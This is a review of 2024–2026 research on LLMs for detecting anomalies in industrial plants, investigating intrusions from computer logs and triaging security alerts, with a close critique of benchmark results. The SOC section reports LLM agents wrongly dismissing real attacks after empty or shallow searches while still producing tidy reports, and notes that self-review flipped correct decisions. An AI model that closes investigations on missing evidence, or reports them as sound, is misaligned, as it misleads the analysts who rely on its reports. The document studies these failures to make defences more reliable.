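DistilBERT needed thousands of labelled cases, but a general LLM might need none. Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues were among the first to test this, in *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?* (2024). Their system, SigLLM, shifts and rounds the readings into whole numbers and writes them out as text. They tried two methods on 492 series, mostly satellite telemetry and web traffic. In the first, they asked the model to list the anomalies. In the second, they had the model forecast the next readings and flagged places where the real ones differed.

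Asking the models directly worked badly, with an average F1 of 0.133 for GPT-3.5 and 0.223 for Mistral-7B. Forecasting with Mistral reached 0.525, which beat a moving average but was 30% below the 0.753 of the best specialised neural network. It was also slow, taking between half an hour and two hours per series. Alnegheimish and colleagues point out that a specialised network trains in less than an hour.

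Those models are now very old, but a newer model has not rescued the method. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert*, reran SigLLM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three collections of web and infrastructure measurements. It averaged 31.5 out of 100 on a strict F1 that counts every time point, against 46.1 for the best of eight trained or statistical detectors. (The scale and data differ from those of 2024, so the two sets of scores should not be compared directly.)

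The same Claude model did much better when it did not have to do the arithmetic. Kang and colleagues built SAGE, a system in which four LLM agents run statistical tools on the original numbers, each looking for one family of anomaly, such as isolated spikes or broken daily cycles. Another agent weighs their findings. SAGE averaged 66.3. Some of that performance comes from the tools, since a simple seasonal decomposition with no LLM scored 53.2 in a supplementary test. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate what the LLM contributes.

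Showing LLMs the measurements as charts may also help. In *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, Zhou (2024) found that LLMs read a series better as an image than as text, but found no evidence that they could understand subtle real-world anomalies. SAGE gives its agents both charts and numbers. However, it examines one series at a time, so it cannot compare a tank's level with its inflow, the comparison that matters most in a plant.

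### The SWaT water plant as a test

Most research on that comparison uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a testbed in Singapore built from real industrial equipment, so its physics is realistic. It has six stages and 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as valves and pumps that act on the process). The recordings cover seven days of normal running and four days that include staged attacks, at one reading per second. Of the 449,920 readings in the second period, 54,584 are labelled as attack, an unrealistically high share of 12%.

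Scores on SWaT also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. USAD, a neural network from 2020, has an F1 score of 71.8 in one of the papers discussed here and 62.8 in another, so scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within a single paper.

A detector built on a language model can still score poorly on SWaT. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports an F1 of 10.3 for GPT4TS, which adapts GPT-2 to time series, against 71.7 for Anomaly Transformer, a network designed to detect anomalies. GPT4TS works like an autoencoder here, raising an alarm when it reconstructs the readings badly. TimesNet, which contains no language model, scored only 9.4 with the same method, so the low score is probably due more to the method than to GPT-2. Hermary and colleagues argue that a powerful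 enough model also reconstructs the anomalies accurately, and so misses them. They chose the alarm thresholds using the test labels, so all of these detectors would probably do worse in a real plant.

Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write a short detection program. Opus spent about an hour revising it, scoring about 100 versions on artificial anomalies inserted into normal data. The LLM does not read the plant's measurements once the detector is in use. The finished program runs on one processor core, and an engineer can read all of it. Opus's detectors ranked first overall on a benchmark of 16 dataset families, but on SWaT the standard F1 was 49.2, behind USAD and three other older methods. Berghaus warns that the detectors may miss kinds of anomaly that the artificial ones do not represent. Even so, this seems one of the better uses of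 an LLM for this task, because engineers can inspect and test the detector before relying on it.

### Digital twins that detect, with an LLM to explain

Several groups in 2026 still used an LLM in the running system but assigned most or all of the detection to other components, which they call digital twins. In the designs below, a digital twin is only recorded data with learned or written rules about normal behaviour, whereas the term usually means a simulation kept synchronized with a real plant.

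Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, learn the rules from normal data. For each combination of valve and pump states, their software records how each sensor usually behaves over 30 readings, including its level, trend and variability. It raises an alarm when a sensor falls outside those ranges. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, instead wrote rules for four patterns of attack and consult an LLM only when no rule gives an answer. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), the same three researchers rely on physical constraints alone for detection, such as "an open valve implies flow". They tested that design on HAI, a testbed that combines real equipment with simulated power generation, and on BATADAL, a water-distribution dataset.

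| Design | The LLM's part | Detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues, on SWaT | GPT-5-mini explains alarms and decides unclear cases | Recall 83.1%, precision 96.2% | About 80 seconds in the one worked example |
| Kampourakis and colleagues, on SWaT | Llama 3.1 or GPT-4.1-mini judges what the rules leave open | All four of their own scenarios, no false alarms in 1,400 readings | At most one 30-second window, moved on one reading at a time |
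| Kampourakis and colleagues, on HAI | GPT-5-mini explains alarms only | 57% of attacks on average, 20 false alarms across five files | 77 time steps on average, then 1–2 seconds for the explanation |

Woo and colleagues report the strongest detection result, an F1 of 89.2 on SWaT. The best earlier detector in their comparison scored 83.7, although they took some of the earlier figures from other papers. Their method's performance does not carry over fully to other plants. On WADI, a water-distribution testbed connected to SWaT with more than twice as many variables, recall fell to 43%. They attribute this to the many possible valve and pump combinations, which leave too few normal examples of each. Learned ranges also reproduce any problems in the recording, including unnoticed attacks.

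In their worked example, attackers had forced an inlet valve open when it should have been closed, so a tank overflowed. GPT-5-mini named that valve and a pump as the likely sources, and according to the attack log, it was right about the valve. A list of two would help an operator with 51 signals to check. But this is one case that the researchers picked. They do not measure how often GPT-5-mini had to decide an unclear case, or how often it was right, so how much the LLM contributed to the 83.1% is unknown.

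Kampourakis and colleagues' perfect score on SWaT deserves much less weight. They acknowledge that they tuned the rules to SWaT and validated them only on these four scenarios. The four rules also describe the same four kinds of attack, so the test gives little evidence about any other kind. Both LLMs gave identical results, which suggests that the rules determined the results. A longer, more informative run of 10,000 readings raised two alarms, at readings 4,896 to 4,902 and 7,586 to 7,597. The valve attack that Woo and colleagues detected runs from about 1,750 to 2,700 seconds. The two papers describe an attack-period recording of the same length, so if they count from the same start, the rules missed about 15 minutes of overt tampering with a valve.

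*Detect First, Explain Later* is more open about how little the LLM adds to detection. The detector's F1 was almost the same with and without GPT-5-mini (0.309 and 0.310), as expected, since the LLM cannot change the verdict. Without its memory of how long each constraint had been violated, the detector found no attacks. That memory also causes the delay, because the system waits for sustained evidence. The paper's abstract contrasts "only 4 false alarm events" on HAI with 328 for Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, but the 4 is an average per file and the text describes the 328 as a total. The comparable total for the paper's detector is 20, which is still a large improvement. However, it missed over 40% of the attacks, nearly all of which Isolation Forest caught.

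*AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way, with a classifier that handles detection and LLM agents that explain its output and answer operators' questions. This arrangement is sensible because the LLM can neither suppress an alarm nor invent one. A wrong explanation can still mislead an operator, so separate tests are needed to check whether explanations are faithful to the detector's evidence. Because the classifier handles detection, these detection rates are not evidence that LLMs can detect attacks.

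### A claim of minutes of warning

Li, Lin and Li, who work for State Grid Corporation of China, make a much bolder claim in *Intelligent Detection and Early Warning of Power System Cybersecurity Threats*. They report that their model gives 3.2 to 4.5 minutes of warning before attacks on power systems. It combines logs, grid measurements, network traffic and the layout of the grid. The model has 147 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2, and sorts its input into five classes rather than writing text.

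Only 6% of the roughly 2 million samples come from a power-system testbed. SWaT supplies 47%, and another 47% come from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a chemical-plant dataset whose anomalies are process faults rather than attacks. The chemical data has one sample every three minutes, so a lead of 3.2 minutes there would be about one reading.

The labels are doubtful too. Li and colleagues list 449,919 attack samples from SWaT, almost exactly the number of readings in the whole four-day attack period. As noted above, only 54,584 of those readings are labelled as attacks in the dataset. If they trained on the labels as listed, 88% of the SWaT "attacks" were normal operation, and the model could score well by recognising which recording a sample came from. That would also undermine the headline accuracy of 95.4%.

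In the worked example, the model's warning is early only relative to the moment when the false data takes effect. An intruder injects the data 4.5 minutes before that moment, and the model flags it 3.2 minutes before. The warning therefore comes more than a minute after the injection, and later still after the break-in that made it possible. Many attacks have no such delay between injection and effect, and an operator could not count on one.

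The figures are also inconsistent. For false data, the lead time is 4.5 minutes in one passage and 3.2 in another. A table of averages gives 8.5 minutes for the model, longer than the lead time for any single type of attack, and 3.3 minutes for a support vector machine, a much older and simpler method. If that table is right, the simpler method achieves the lower end of the claimed warning times. Given these inconsistencies, and because Li and colleagues themselves write that performance against zero-day exploits "remains uncertain", the results are not a sound basis for planning a response.

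Measurements are unlikely to give early warning, because they cannot be inconsistent with the physics until someone has changed the process or the data. The Ukrainian attackers of 2015 apparently had access for months before they operated a breaker, and any traces they left in that time would have been in computer logs.

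## Finding a multi-step intrusion in computer logs

An operating system can record every program that starts, every file a program reads or writes, and every address it contacts. Most steps of an intrusion look ordinary in such a log, because logins, program starts, new files in temporary folders and network connections also happen on a normal working day. The evidence is in how the steps are linked. For example, a web server rarely has a good reason to write a file that then runs as a program and reads the list of user accounts.

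These logs matter to a plant because an intruder usually has to get through ordinary computers before reaching the controllers. The passwords, network diagrams and engineering software that control the plant are on Windows and Linux machines, and a well-run site lets only a few of those machines connect to its controllers. The 2015 attackers in Ukraine therefore started with office email. If a controller is exposed directly to the internet, as in the US agencies' August 2026 advisory, an intruder can skip this route, and the office logs may contain nothing useful.

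### Fitting the log into the model

An LLM can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and most logs are far longer. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, recorded 1,782,760 lines from a Windows machine in three minutes. Software then merged redundant events and rewrote the rest as short statements of which program did what to which file, leaving 3,189 lines.

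The models still had to process these shortened logs in pieces of 400 lines. The start and end of an attack can fall into different pieces, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. On harmless logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 pieces as attacks, while GPT-5 flagged 12.

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HIDBench*, instead shorten the log until the relevant part fits in one piece. Their procedure has four steps:

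1. Software cuts a window out of the log. The window covers the period of the attack, taken from the official record of the exercise, plus an equally long period before it and another after it.
2. The LLM reads the commands in the window and picks out the most suspicious ones, with a reason for each.
3. Software collects everything connected to those commands, such as the program that started them, the files they touched and the addresses they contacted. It writes out this map of connections as text.
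4. The LLM reads the map, describes the attack in order, and lists the programs, files and addresses it considers malicious.

The third step can bring in events that look harmless on their own, as well as unrelated programs that happened to access the same files.

### One intrusion as a defender sees it

One of the attacks in the benchmark took place on a server that handled a website and email. In simplified form, the log contains this chain:

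- The web server program writes a file with a meaningless name into the temporary folder.
- The file runs as a program and contacts two outside addresses.
- The new program reads the list of user accounts.
- It looks through the folder where the system keeps its logs and writes a new file there.

Around these events, the server delivers mail, runs scheduled jobs and accepts remote logins. In a sample run from Sun and colleagues' paper, Claude Opus 4.6 went through this routine activity, set it aside and singled out the strange file. The run took about 28 seconds and cost 16 cents.

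The answer also had flaws. Opus reported that its map contained no outside addresses, whereas DeepSeek named both outside addresses when analysing the same attack. The final step cannot recover anything that an earlier step leaves out. Opus also listed one of the website's own pages as suspicious, apparently on the assumption that the attacker had entered through it. In a second attack on the same kind of server, DeepSeek identified the core of the intrusion but also flagged ordinary configuration files and mail programs.

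### Nine models on three families of logs

Two of the dataset families, DARPA-E3 and DARPA-E5, come from exercises in which hired attackers broke into monitored machines. The third, NodLink, comes from a simulated company network. None of them contains a control system. The table gives averages over the nine models and the three logs in each family. The MCC, the second row of precision figures and the last false positive rate are calculated from the paper's full results.

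| | DARPA-E3 | DARPA-E5 | NodLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events belonging to an attack | 0.004–0.13% | 0.005–0.05% | 3.3–5.6% |
| Average precision stated in the paper's text | 0.893 | 0.614 | not stated |
| Average precision calculated from its full results | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Average false positive rate | 0.008% | 0.128% | 0.92% |
| Average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

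The stated precision of 0.614 for DARPA-E5 cannot be right, because no model scored above 0.5 on any of the three E5 logs. About six in seven flagged items were harmless, so the models did much worse on this noisier data than the paper's text suggests. The sixteenfold rise in the false positive rate does match the full results. Even a rate of 0.128% would produce many false alarms on a machine that records millions of events a day.

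Precision says nothing about missed attacks, so Sun and colleagues also report the MCC, which uses all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of attack events the model flags, FN is the number of attack events it misses, FP is the number of harmless events it flags, and TN is the number of harmless events it passes. When attacks are rare and the model flags few harmless events, the result is close to the square root of the product of precision and recall.

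The E3 log called THEIA shows why this matters. GPT-4.1 had perfect precision there but an MCC of only 0.25. The log has 64 attack events among 121,263, and the scores fit a model that flagged four of them and nothing else:

(4 × 121,199 − 0 × 60) ÷ √(4 × 64 × 121,199 × 121,259) = 0.25

The best model on this log, Opus 4.6, found about six, with one false alarm. Four correct findings may be enough to alert a defender to an intrusion, but a team that removed only what the model had listed would leave most of the attack in place.

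The near-perfect scores on another E3 log, TRACE, are hard to interpret. According to the paper, TRACE contains four attack events. A model with no false alarms would then have an MCC of 1 if it found all four and about 0.87 if it found three, but most of the models have 0.98. The E3 averages include these scores.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues cite two recent detectors that do not use LLMs. Orthrus had an average precision of 0.66 on E3 and 0.43 on E5, and Velox had 0.85 and 0.12. The set-ups differ, since both detectors first learned from attack-free logs of the same machines. Still, these figures give no reason to think an LLM is the better primary detector. Sun and colleagues recommend using LLMs for triage and investigation instead.

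### Cautious and over-sensitive models

Sun and colleagues also sort the models by their false positive rates. They call Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 conservative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 over-sensitive. These labels ignore missed attacks, which makes caution look better than it is. On the smallest NodLink log, with 16 attack events among 481, the published scores imply the following counts:

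| Model | Attack events found, of 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 21 |

Many defenders would prefer GPT-5.2's result on this log, although its high false positive rate makes it over-sensitive by the paper's thresholds.

Running a model several times and taking a majority vote helps the less stable models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek did little better than chance on a single run but became competitive with a vote over three runs, while Opus did about as well with one run as with three. Using more than three runs added almost nothing.

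Asking a model to review its own answer had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's MCC rose from 0.510 to 0.675 when it reviewed each answer before the vote, but fell to 0.476 when it reviewed only the result of the vote. DeepSeek did best with a single review after the vote, and Claude's MCC fell either way. An operator would therefore have to test self-review on the model and logs it plans to use before relying on it.

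### Searching without knowing when the attack happened

This benchmark's most important limit comes from its first step, in which the researchers cut every window around the known time of the attack. The model therefore never had to find that time, which may be the hardest part in a real network. Anand and colleagues made the task easier in a similar way, since most of their attack samples from DARPA cover only 20 seconds around a known event.

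*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events, with no hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attack behaviour. Opus reached that level in five of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

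That result dates from April 2026, and newer models may well do better. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that Simbian, the security company that developed the test, has since run it on 11 models and none passed. It also reports that each search was limited to 50 database queries, which is tight for so many records. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, Simbian also claims 95% accuracy at customers' sites when it surrounds the model with its own software. However, Simbian sells that kind of product, and accuracy means little when attacks are rare.

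The labels in this benchmark come from Sigma rules, published signatures for suspicious log entries. Running the same rules would in principle find every labelled event, so rules should be the first tool for detecting known behaviour. The benchmark tests whether a model can search a large log unaided, and it provides little evidence about attacks that no rule describes.

Even when a model finds the right records, it may not put them together correctly. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored each stage of the reconstruction separately on 69 cases with 849 attack steps. The best of the six set-ups it tested handled only 39.6% of the steps correctly at every stage. Smaller models often failed to use evidence they had already retrieved. Larger ones mostly used it but had trouble putting it in order, which matters because defenders use the order to work out where the intruder came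 in. Unrelated records also made evidence harder to find. On the longest attacks, GPT-5.5 retrieved some evidence for 94% of the steps when the log held little else, and for 72% in the fuller raw logs.

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also gave the models no clue about the attack and asked for the full chain of attack steps. It reports that multi-agent systems built on leading LLMs still struggle. Its 450 cases average 531,000 characters of logs, but 318 contain only one attack step.

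Results are better when the model starts from an alert or an open incident. Microsoft's agent re-examines existing incidents for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.78 with GPT-5.4 and 0.66 with the older GPT-4.1. The product's own developers ran this test offline, but it suggests that newer models help.

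*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of a security vendor, tested newer models on two simulated companies. Each investigation began with a short alert, and the model had to list the addresses, web domains and email accounts that were part of the attack. Across five ways of organising the work, GPT-5.5 found 82% to 88% of these, but 28% to 39% of what it listed was not part of the attack. Tripling the number of events changed the results only slightly.

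Newer models did not reliably fix the precision problem. In the simplest of the five arrangements, GPT-5.6 Terra had a precision of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.7. Their recall was almost the same, between 0.79 and 0.82.

### Intruders who use the computer's own tools

The hardest intruders to find are those who misuse legitimate tools, such as the administration tools built into Windows. This method is known as living off the land. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American communications, energy and water companies that Microsoft documented in May 2023. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign stayed hidden for more than 18 months using only legitimate Windows tools.

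Administrators use the same tools as intruders to list user accounts, read system settings and copy the account database. These commands become suspicious when they follow each other within an hour on a machine where nobody had planned any work.

Shoeb and colleagues tested detectors on 50 commands from published reports on Volt Typhoon and 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. BERT, a compact model, found only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands. It had been 99.29% accurate on their ordinary validation data, where about 94% of the commands were harmless.

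Their own system adds three components to BERT: one examines individual characters, one compares up to five commands from the same hour, and one measures how unusual a command is. It found 94% of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The harmless commands were deliberately difficult to classify, so the false-alarm rate on everyday activity should be lower, but 10% would be unworkable on a machine where administrators use these tools all day. Comparing commands added only two percentage points of accuracy, less than one would expect from the argument about sequences, although the system had only 355 malicious sequences to learn from. With a one-hour window, the system also cannot connect steps that an intruder spreads over weeks.

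General LLMs can look further back, but they have the same difficulty. In the simulated companies of Amouyal and colleagues, agents investigating an employee who copied files in bulk before resigning found only 50% to 66% of the relevant events, compared with an average of 97% for quick attacks within a single session. Every action in the theft used a valid account with legitimate access, so the agents had to compare the volume and timing with that person's normal work, and often didn't. They also struggled with slow attacks, where they noticed the first suspicious event but did not follow what happened days later.

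### From the office to the controller

For a plant, the most important step to detect is the move from one machine to the next, because that is how an intruder gets from the office to the control network. It was also the hardest step for the five 2025 models that Anand and colleagues tested. In the DARPA logs, each model detected between one and seven of 19 such moves. One reason may be that the models depend on suspicious-looking names, which are absent when the connected machines have ordinary names. Across all tasks, 18 of the 19 false alarms shared by at least four models relied heavily on such names, for example a scheduled task called "clear_logs".

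Logs from control rooms are scarce, which helps explain why researchers have mostly tested LLMs on logs from office computers and servers. For *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) built a small testbed to supply some. It has a real controller running on a Raspberry Pi, a simulated chemical reactor, an operator screen and a historian. They recorded 48 hours of normal operation and 22 hours with attacks, collecting logs from the supervisory computer and the controller, along with Modbus traffic and process measurements.

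In one of their four campaigns, an insider replaces the controller's program with one that removes safety protections, and falsifies the sensor readings. The insider then restores the original program and deletes the historian's records of that period. The decisive steps appear only in the computer logs, so a detector that read only the network traffic or the measurements would have little chance of explaining what happened.

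Shibbir and Tosh trained autoencoders on the normal data and did not test an LLM. The detector for the computer logs caught 24 of 32 attack phases, compared with 22 for Modbus traffic and 17 for the measurements. Adding the three anomaly scores together caught all 32 and flagged 1.4% of the normal one-minute windows. This gives plant owners a reason to collect logs from operator and engineering computers and compare them with the other two sources, whether or not an LLM later reads the results.

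## Investigating alerts in a security operations centre

A company usually sends the alerts from all its detectors to one team, its security operations centre (SOC). Its analysts work from a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a searchable store of logs and alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, look at each alert first and either close it or escalate it. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts in depth. Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for intruders that no alert has revealed.

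That first decision, whether to dismiss or escalate an alert, is called alert triage. A centre often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025), and only a small fraction point to a real threat. In many of the others, the detection rule worked as intended but the activity was harmless. For example, a scheduled backup can trigger a rule that looks for large encrypted transfers at night. Someone has to look up local facts in several systems to identify the cause of each alert, which is why so many researchers want to give the job to an LLM.

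### Why a wrong dismissal is the worse error

Closing an alert about a real attack can do more harm than escalating a harmless one, because a colleague will correct the needless escalation after losing some time, but nobody may ever look at the closed alert again. The usual example is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, where staff overlooked alerts about the intrusion.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason, specific to LLMs, for treating missed attacks as worse than false alarms. It argues that a model that wrongly escalates an alert has often been cautious about ambiguous signs, while one that wrongly dismisses an alert has more likely failed to find the evidence or invented a harmless explanation. The paper does not test this claim, but its scoring formula reflects it by weighting the detection of attacks nine times as heavily as the rejection of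 false alarms.

An agent could avoid wrongly dismissing attacks by escalating every alert, but that would leave all the work to the analysts. Triage results therefore need to include both the share of attacks missed and the share of alerts escalated.

### How an agent investigates an alert

An LLM agent is a model that can call software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe one that they built for the SOC of a large university. Suppose an alert reports contact with a suspicious outside address. The agent then makes a chain of lookups:

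1. It checks services that track malicious addresses to find out whether this one is known.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it around the time of the alert.
3. It looks up which device was using that internal address at the time, because addresses change hands.
4. It looks up who owns the device.

The agent drafts a report from the results, and an analyst decides whether to close the ticket. All the agent's tools are read-only, so a faulty investigation wastes time but does not change any systems.

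Each search depends on the result of the one before. The agent also has to judge when it has searched enough. If it stops too early, it can miss an attack and still write a tidy report.

### Five ways of organising the investigation

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of this task so far. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded office-network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The sample contains 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

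The researchers gave the alerts one at a time to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It could retrieve related alerts, search for a user or address, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes and rare combinations before it had to dismiss or escalate each alert. The researchers ran the same model in five arrangements. Some counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
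|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a decision | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then the model criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then the model writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

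The simplest arrangement did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most attacks.

GPT-4.1 could recognise most of these attacks. All five arrangements missed 26 of the 225, but each of the other 199 was escalated by at least one. Whether the model recognised an attack therefore depended heavily on how the investigation went.

### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

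Tsegai and colleagues went through the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

The model treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. This error is easy to miss because most alerts are harmless. Investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so a manager who checked a few closed alerts could well conclude that the agent was working. The agent also dismissed attack alerts after finding some records, which accounted for 391 of the 602 that the five arrangements missed between them.

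Self-review also introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong, and it reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model reinterpreted the information it already had without retrieving any more.

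This seems to conflict with a result from *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on querying 57 tables of security logs to answer questions about an attack. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could criticise a failed attempt and try again. But the agent retried only after the scoring system had marked its first answer wrong, and retrying without self-criticism also scored 0.563. The gain came from the scoring system's feedback, which an analyst or agent closing a real alert does not have.

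The third problem was that the agents investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks dismissals. Four of the five arrangements found less before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

### A proposer, a challenger and a judge

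Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA to address these problems. It divides the work between three LLM roles and one ordinary program. All four share a record that they can add to but not change.

1. The Strategist decides what to search for, and the program runs the searches. The program records an empty result separately from a search that failed.
2. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to propose a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
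3. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks whether the evidence supports the verdict, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. A search that finds nothing is not enough on its own to justify dismissal.

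In one example, an employee's email account had seven logins in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert as automated misuse, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that the record contained no failed logins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that really were attacks. The agent now searched about twice as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents on average, so 10,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $1,100.

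### How much the 3.1% shows

The improvement is large, but the debate between the three roles does not seem to explain it. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time in a smaller test with 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. These counts follow from their published rates:

| Roles used | Attack alerts caught, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 50 | 5 |
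| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 |
| All three | 50 | 1 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, with less than a fifth of the processing. The other two roles reduced false alarms. In the main test, too, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them decisions to escalate harmless alerts. The Judge never triggered a second round.

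The fall in missed attacks is therefore probably due more to how the Strategist works, including its new instructions. Under these, it should treat dismissing an alert as the riskier decision. It should also not assume that a scanning alert is harmless because it finds no related events, since the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. These instructions are sensible, and they also fit the test data very closely.

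The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are mostly web scanning, in which an attacker requests many pages to find out what a server holds. Two detection rules for web requests that end in an error produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed seven attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. Nobody could have chosen that filter in advance, and on a busy public website harmless visitors trigger the same rules. But the filter's success on ALERT-BENCH means the benchmark hardly tests whether an agent can tell an attack from similar harmless activity.

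Of the five attack alerts that came from anything else, AIDA missed all three from a scan for network services and caught one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Three of its seven misses in total had log lines identical to harmless ones, so no agent could have recognised them from the line alone. Five alerts are too few to give a detection rate, so this test provides very little evidence about the later steps of an intrusion, which matter most to a plant.

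The design also drew on failures found in the same 1,247 alerts later used to test it. Tsegai and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the prompts on 170 other alerts and freezing the prompts before the final run, though those 170 came from the same four days. A second office recording, with more varied attacks, is a fairer test. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts there (95%), but with so few alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 24%.

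GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may need less help, but their performance varies widely. With the same AIDA prompts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score on the 300 alerts, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks. A centre therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

### When the model receives the right file

In March 2026 a Canadian team, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, had reported much better triage in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. The paper introduced SIABench, which includes 100 alerts from one traffic dataset and 35 from another. The numbers below are for correct verdicts.

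| Model | First dataset: attacks | First dataset: false alarms | Second dataset: attacks | Second dataset: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

The main difference from ALERT-BENCH is that the model was given the evidence instead of having to find it. Each alert came with a recording of about 10,000 network packets that contained the traffic in question. The model still had to analyse the recording with tools, but it could not dismiss an alert wrongly because it had searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, which was the most common reason for wrong dismissals in ALERT-BENCH.

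The recordings may also have made the verdict easier to reach. The first dataset stores harmless and malicious traffic in separate files, so a model could often answer correctly by checking whether the file contained any attack. In a real SIEM, harmless and malicious activity are mixed. Many of the attacks, such as floods of traffic and password guessing, are also easy to spot once someone looks at the right packets.

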